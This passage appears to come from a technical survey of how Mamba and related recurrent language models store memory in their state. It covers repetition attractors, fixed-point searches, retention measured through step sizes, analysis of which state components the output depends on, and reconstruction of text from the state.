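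No study appears to have checked this condition in a trained Mamba language model or followed its state through a repetition loop. The closest measurements come from Transformers. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) tested four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. Greedy decoding looped on 33 to 37 of 40 prompts at every size, and the hidden state converged to a periodic orbit. A measured barrier to leaving the loop grew between the second and sixth repetitions in 135 of 139 loops, then levelled off, so loops become harder to leave but not inescapable.

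*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) described Transformers getting stuck repeating sentences when decoding maximises probability. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found looping at low temperature in all the open reasoning models it tested on competition mathematics. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, while its larger teacher model rarely looped.

These findings may not carry over to Mamba. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) attributes the persistence of loops to attention that concentrates on recently repeated tokens, and a purely recurrent Mamba has no attention. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) finds that repetition arises from several mechanisms even within Transformers.

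A model's whole output text can also be fed back to it as input. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence and then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. The paraphrases tended to alternate between two similar groups, even when the researchers switched prompts or models between rounds. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports fixed points and short cycles in repeated rewriting, and finds that random sampling delays them. In these experiments the text carries the information from round to round, so a cycle is little evidence about the hidden state. Wang and colleagues did not test any state-space models.

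### Mamba in other closed loops

Evidence for Mamba itself comes from predicting physical systems. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PhyxMamba*, trained stacked Mamba layers to continue chaotic trajectories from their own predictions. A chaotic system amplifies small differences, and its Lyapunov time is the typical time they take to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). The model received one Lyapunov time of data, or 30 points, and then predicted the next ten Lyapunov times. The table compares its errors with the best competing result on each measure (lower is better).

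| System | Short-term forecast error | Mismatch in the distribution of states | Error in the Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz63 | 3.26 vs 5.34 | 1.13 vs 1.59 | 0.198 vs 0.222 |
| Rössler | 2.84 vs 14.88 | 0.034 vs 0.137 | 0.016 vs 0.029 |
| Lorenz96 | 20.28 vs 36.42 | 15.44 vs 16.83 | 0.204 vs 0.216 |

All three systems have positive Lyapunov exponents, whereas a Mamba stack's exponent is negative when its inputs are fixed. These results are compatible because, in the closed loop, a change in the state also changes the next input. In the tanh example, the slope at zero is 0.9 with the input fixed but 1.1 in the closed loop at k = 2.

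Liu, Zhao and colleagues warn that models trained only for pointwise accuracy can collapse to fixed points or cycles instead of reproducing the right attractor. They therefore added a training stage in which the model runs on its own output and is penalised if its distribution of states differs from the true one. Ten Lyapunov times is also a short test of long-run behaviour.

Louw and Ortega (2025), in *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems*, prove that a closed loop of this kind reproduces long-run statistics under certain conditions. The true system must keep its qualitative behaviour under small changes to its rule, and its long-run distribution must be mixing or attracting. The learned system must also closely match both the true rule and its derivatives. The predicted distributions then remain accurate at every horizon, although predictions of individual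 points can still fail. Their experiments used echo state networks, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training a Mamba model achieves the required match.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) studies recurrent networks that play video games, where each action changes the game and therefore the next input. In eight games, the hidden states of ordinary recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba traced similar closed curves when projected to a few dimensions. The paper interprets these curves as stable limit cycles of the player and game together. However, the curves alone do not show that a disturbed state returns to the cycle. Their periods also match the length of an episode, so the repetition may come from the game.

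## Finding stored memory in a trained layer

A numerical search for fixed points is a natural first step in studying a network, because you can run it without any prior idea of how the network works. For an update h → F(h), Sussillo and Barak's method minimises q(h) = ½|F(h) − h|² from many starting states.

In the tanh unit with w = 2, every search that starts between −0.44 and 0.44 ends at zero, the repelling fixed point. Searches that start elsewhere end at +0.957 or −0.957.

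A minimum of q need not be a fixed point. Such false minima usually occur where a small step along the velocity leaves the velocity unchanged. Doya's unit, x → 5σ(x) + b, has a false minimum at b = −2.7, just after its upper attractor has vanished. The search can stop near x = 0.96, although the state there still moves by 0.044 per step.

Researchers therefore have to choose an input, a set of starting states and a cut-off for q. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) sets the input to zero and starts from states that trained networks visited while classifying reviews. It reports a line attractor, a line of approximate fixed points that nearby states approach. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) starts from 10,000 visited states. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching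 in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses six starting states for each activity pattern, accepts a point if its squared movement is below 10⁻¹⁰, and merges nearby solutions.

The search can still miss fixed points. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) compares an exact method with an approximate one on a piecewise-linear network with 17 fixed points. When both methods solve the same number of equations, the approximate one generally misses some of the fixed points. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) say it can also be hard to choose which fixed point to linearise around.

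### The same search on a Mamba layer

With its input held constant, a Mamba-1 state number follows h → ah + b, so

q(h) = ½((1 − a)h − b)².

This is a parabola with its only minimum at the fixed point b/(1 − a), so a search from any starting state ends at a value we can calculate directly. When the channel input is zero, b = 0, so the search returns h = 0 whatever the layer has learned.

In a slow channel, the search can also return false fixed points. If Δ|A| is 0.000005 and nothing enters the state, a state of 1 moves by 0.000005 per step. A cut-off of 10⁻¹⁰ on the squared movement would then accept every starting state between −2 and 2.

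A Mamba layer can imitate a line attractor by combining one slow state number with several fast ones, but its transitions show this directly.

### What to measure instead

The useful quantities to measure are the layer's step sizes, writes and readouts on particular texts. The table pairs each question about memory with a measurement.

| Question | Measurement | What the weights alone give |
|---|---|---|
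| How long does a state number keep a value? | exp(−\|A\| × sum of Δ over the span) | relative decay rates within a channel; in the first layer, Δ for any chosen tokens |
| Which tokens write, hold or erase? | transition and write at each token | both, for any chosen tokens in the first layer |
| Does a sequence that should change nothing leave the state unchanged? | combined update over the sequence | the combined update in the first layer, but not which states the model uses |
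| Does the output depend on the stored direction? | change the state, then continue the text | only the layer's direct response, if we also choose the readout |

We can learn more about the first layer from the weights because its inputs, the token embeddings, are themselves weights. For deeper layers, we have to run the model and record Δ, B and C.

Retention depends on the sum of Δ|A| from the token that writes a value to the token that uses it. Suppose a value enters a state number with |A| = 1, and 399 of the next 400 tokens have Δ = 0.001 while one has Δ = 0.7. The sum is about 1.1, so 33% of the value remains. The half-life formula assumes constant Δ, so it would miss the one token that caused most of the decay.

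**Writing and erasing.** The recorded transition shows how much of the old value a token keeps, and the recorded write shows what it adds. We should compare the size of a write with how much that number in the state usually varies, since a write of 0.1 may be large for one number and negligible for another.

In their phonebook experiments, Yarden and colleagues compared the gates at the requested phone number with those at other phone numbers. They averaged the softplus inputs, because averaging after a nonlinear function can distort the comparison. To check whether the recurrent state contained the answer, they replaced each phone number with one of 20 professions and trained linear classifiers to read the requested profession from the state at later entries. The classifiers succeeded in earlier layers and with higher accuracy when an extra word marked the right entry. This agrees with their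 step-size swaps, which also suggested weak writing to the state.

**The return map.** To test a sequence that should leave the stored memory unchanged, we multiply its recorded transitions to get A_s and run the layer on it from a zero state to get b_s. The return map is h → A_s h + b_s. In the cup task, we apply this map to the average state for each cup order and check whether those states move and whether the differences between them shrink. In a deeper layer, this calculation assumes that the layers below produce the same coefficients for every starting order.

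In the earlier parity example with a multiplier of −0.987, the return multiplier for the sequence 11 is about 0.97.

Chung and colleagues estimate the number of repetitions before failure as half the separation between states divided by the average drift per repetition, with both measured through the readout. They could not recover the drift from a trained model, because errors outside the separating directions can leak into those directions. Repeating the sequence many times is therefore safer than extrapolating from one pass. It is also safer to add the perturbation test and the distinguishability ratio from their experiments.

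If a classifier can read a value from the state, the value is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, we can replace the stored component with one from another text, continue with the same tokens and compare the outputs. If the replacement shifts the state of one affine layer by d, that layer's output before the gate changes by exactly C_tᵀP_t d, so doubling d doubles the change. The layers above respond nonlinearly, so measuring the full effect requires running the model. Random displacements of the same size are a useful control.

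### Which state numbers the output uses

Bhattacharya found an exact way to measure how much a Mamba-1 channel relies on each state number. The channel's output is a sum, so state number i contributes

m_i = (output gate) × C_i × h_i

at each token. If G_ij is the sum of m_i m_j over a stretch of text, then the squared error from dropping any set of state numbers is the sum of G_ij over all pairs in that set.

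The squared error from dropping several state numbers depends on the products between their contributions as well as on their individual sizes. If two state numbers contribute 3 and −3 at every token, dropping either one causes a squared error of 9 per token, but dropping both causes none. A ranking by individual size would rate both as important.

Bhattacharya tested Mamba-1 models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Falcon-Mamba-7B and two Mamba-2 models on 1,024-token stretches of prose, code and technical text. Across 4,464 settings, the predicted error typically matched the measured error to about one part in a million. In Mamba-2, the formula holds only as far as a normalisation step that mixes the contributions.

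Which numbers in the state were most useful depended on the text. In the most affected layers, keeping the same half of the state for every text caused about twice the error of keeping the best half for each text. The table gives the perplexity of the whole model.

| Model | Full state | Fixed 8 of 16 | 8 chosen on the scored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 130M | 12.38 | 14.16 | 11.84 |
| Mamba, 2.8B | 6.82 | 7.43 | 6.66 |
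| Falcon-Mamba, 7B | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.44 |

The method in the last column can't be used for compression, because its choice of state numbers depends on the tokens the model has to predict. When Bhattacharya chose the state numbers using the first half of each text and scored the second half, the 130M model recovered only a quarter of the gain over the fixed choice and did not beat the full state.

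To find the cause, Bhattacharya froze one signal at a time by replacing it with its average, then divided the error of the text-specific choice by the error of the fixed choice. A ratio of 1 means that choosing for each text does not reduce the error. In the middle layers of the 130M model, the ratio was 0.70 with no signal frozen. It rose to 0.96 with B frozen and 0.84 with C frozen, but only to 0.72 with Δ frozen.

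All the state numbers in a channel share one Δ, so Δ mainly controls how strongly a token writes, while B controls where the write goes. The finding above is therefore compatible with the phonebook result, where changing Δ at ten tokens decided whether retrieval succeeded. The shared Δ also explains why ranking state numbers by step-size activity worked badly, giving a perplexity of 52.5 at half the state.

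The set of important state numbers changed most among the slow ones. Bhattacharya calculated their time constants from the average Δ, which rare resets can distort.

### The head that tracks variables in code

The DeltaNet that Siems and colleagues trained on Python sessions is a clearer example of memory that has been located. In theory, a DeltaNet head that tracks swaps needs β near 2 and keys confined to the directions that distinguish the possible orders. Four dimensions are enough for five variables.

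Siems and colleagues ran sessions of 512 commands, with a print statement every four commands, and recorded β in every head. Head 3 in layer 12 was the only head that consistently set β near 2. Its keys also occupied a much lower-dimensional space than those of any other head.

They then scaled down β in layer 12, one head at a time, until that head's eigenvalues lay between 0 and 1 instead of between −1 and 1. On sessions of 64 commands, accuracy fell substantially when they scaled head 3 and stayed the same when they scaled any other head. The predicted mechanism, the recorded values and the intervention all agree, which is strong evidence that head 3 does the tracking. However, β multiplies the write as well as the transition, so the test does not isolate the effect of the negative eigenvalue. Scaling β only in the transition would isolate it.

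### Reconstructing text from the state

If we don't know what a layer stores, we can try to recover the whole input from its state. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, a frozen, pretrained Mamba reads a text and passes its final recurrent and convolution states to a second Mamba, which learns to reproduce the text. The researchers trained a separate second model for each text length from 4 to 256 tokens.

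For the 130M model, the overlap score between the original text and its reconstruction fell from 98.6 out of 100 at 4 tokens to 85.0 at 128 and 66.6 at 256. In 256-token news passages, its reconstructions omitted 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of organisation names. The model with 1.4 billion parameters omitted 22.7% and 12.3%. For 256 random number tokens, the 130M model's overlap score was 0.5.

These rates depend on the second model as well as on what the state stores. The second model may fail to decode information that is present, as the researchers acknowledge. It may also guess a predictable word that the state no longer contains. Numbers are hard to guess, which could partly explain why they are omitted so often. The researchers suggest that their rarity in the training data is also partly responsible. In a sample of that data, each distinct number appeared about 14 times on average,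 compared with about 16,000 for each determiner, such as "the".

### Using a suspected bottleneck to improve a model

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for the layer that limits Mamba-130M. They split the weights into sparsely used components and measured how widely each layer spread its processing over them. The spread was widest at layer 20. Removing that layer changed the model's predictions by 813 on a standard measure of divergence, compared with 1.0 for each neighbouring layer. They traced much of the effect to the bias that sets the step size.

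Next, they zeroed individual activation components in layer 20. Zeroing any one of 435 components lowered accuracy by at least 2%, and they multiplied these by 5. They multiplied another 155, which had little effect when zeroed, by 2. In Mamba-130M, accuracy at finding a fact in a long text rose from 84% to 92%. Across seven models and six benchmarks, they report an average improvement of 8.27%.

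The evidence that layer 20 is a memory bottleneck is weaker than these gains suggest. A large effect from removing a layer shows that the model depends on that layer, but doesn't show that the layer limits the model's performance. The method also selected 668 of 768 components as "Delta-sensitive" based on the variance of their activations rather than on Δ itself.

Some of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. The average gain for Mamba is 23.32%, which is higher than the largest gain, 17.5% on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. In a separate comparison, the unmodified model and the model steered at layer 20 both score 72.5% on IFEval.

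Mohan and colleagues also trained a modified model from scratch. It averaged 81.67% on the long-context benchmark RULER at 1,000 tokens, compared with 72.57% for Mamba-130M. But they made seven changes at once, including adding attention, and did not test them separately. Measuring accumulated Δ in layer 20 before and after the changes would show whether retention improved.

### Pitfalls in reading a state

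The size of a raw state value has no fixed meaning, because multiplying h_i and B_i by 1,000 and dividing C_i by 1,000 leaves the output unchanged. In Mamba-2, where a whole head shares one decay, any invertible mixing of the state's coordinates also preserves the output if we adjust B and C to match. Transitions and contributions such as C_i h_i are therefore safer to compare across models than raw states.

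*Lost in State Space* (2026) reports that ten sentences on unrelated topics gave Mamba-130M states whose first eight numbers differed only in the fourth decimal place. Comparing raw states by distance may therefore be misleading. The states could still hold information about the sentences, because a large readout weight can magnify a small difference and eight numbers are a tiny part of the state.

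A slow channel can also hold a value that is never read. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) describes a recall circuit in which an item written along B_j contributes to a later output in proportion to B_jᵀC_t. If B_j = (1, 0) and C_t = (0, 1), the contribution is zero however well the state has kept the item. A later token with a different C_t might still read it, so an intervention has to cover the tokens where the value is needed. Changing how an item is written without changing how it is read can break a match between the two that the output depends on, as the rotation experiments in Mamba-3 showed.

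Tests with constant input have a different problem, because long runs of one token are rare in ordinary text. In the auto-encoder study, when the input was one repeated token, the 130M model's reconstructions usually contained the right token but consistently had the right number of copies only for runs of four. For longer runs, the second model kept generating tokens until it reached its limit of 300.

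The approach to a fixed point eventually erases the count, but probably not after only eight copies. By then, a state number with |A| = 1 and Δ = 0.01 has covered only 8% of the distance to its fixed point. A more likely cause is that the second model was trained on ordinary text, where such runs are rare. Recording Δ on the kind of text the model normally processes avoids this problem.
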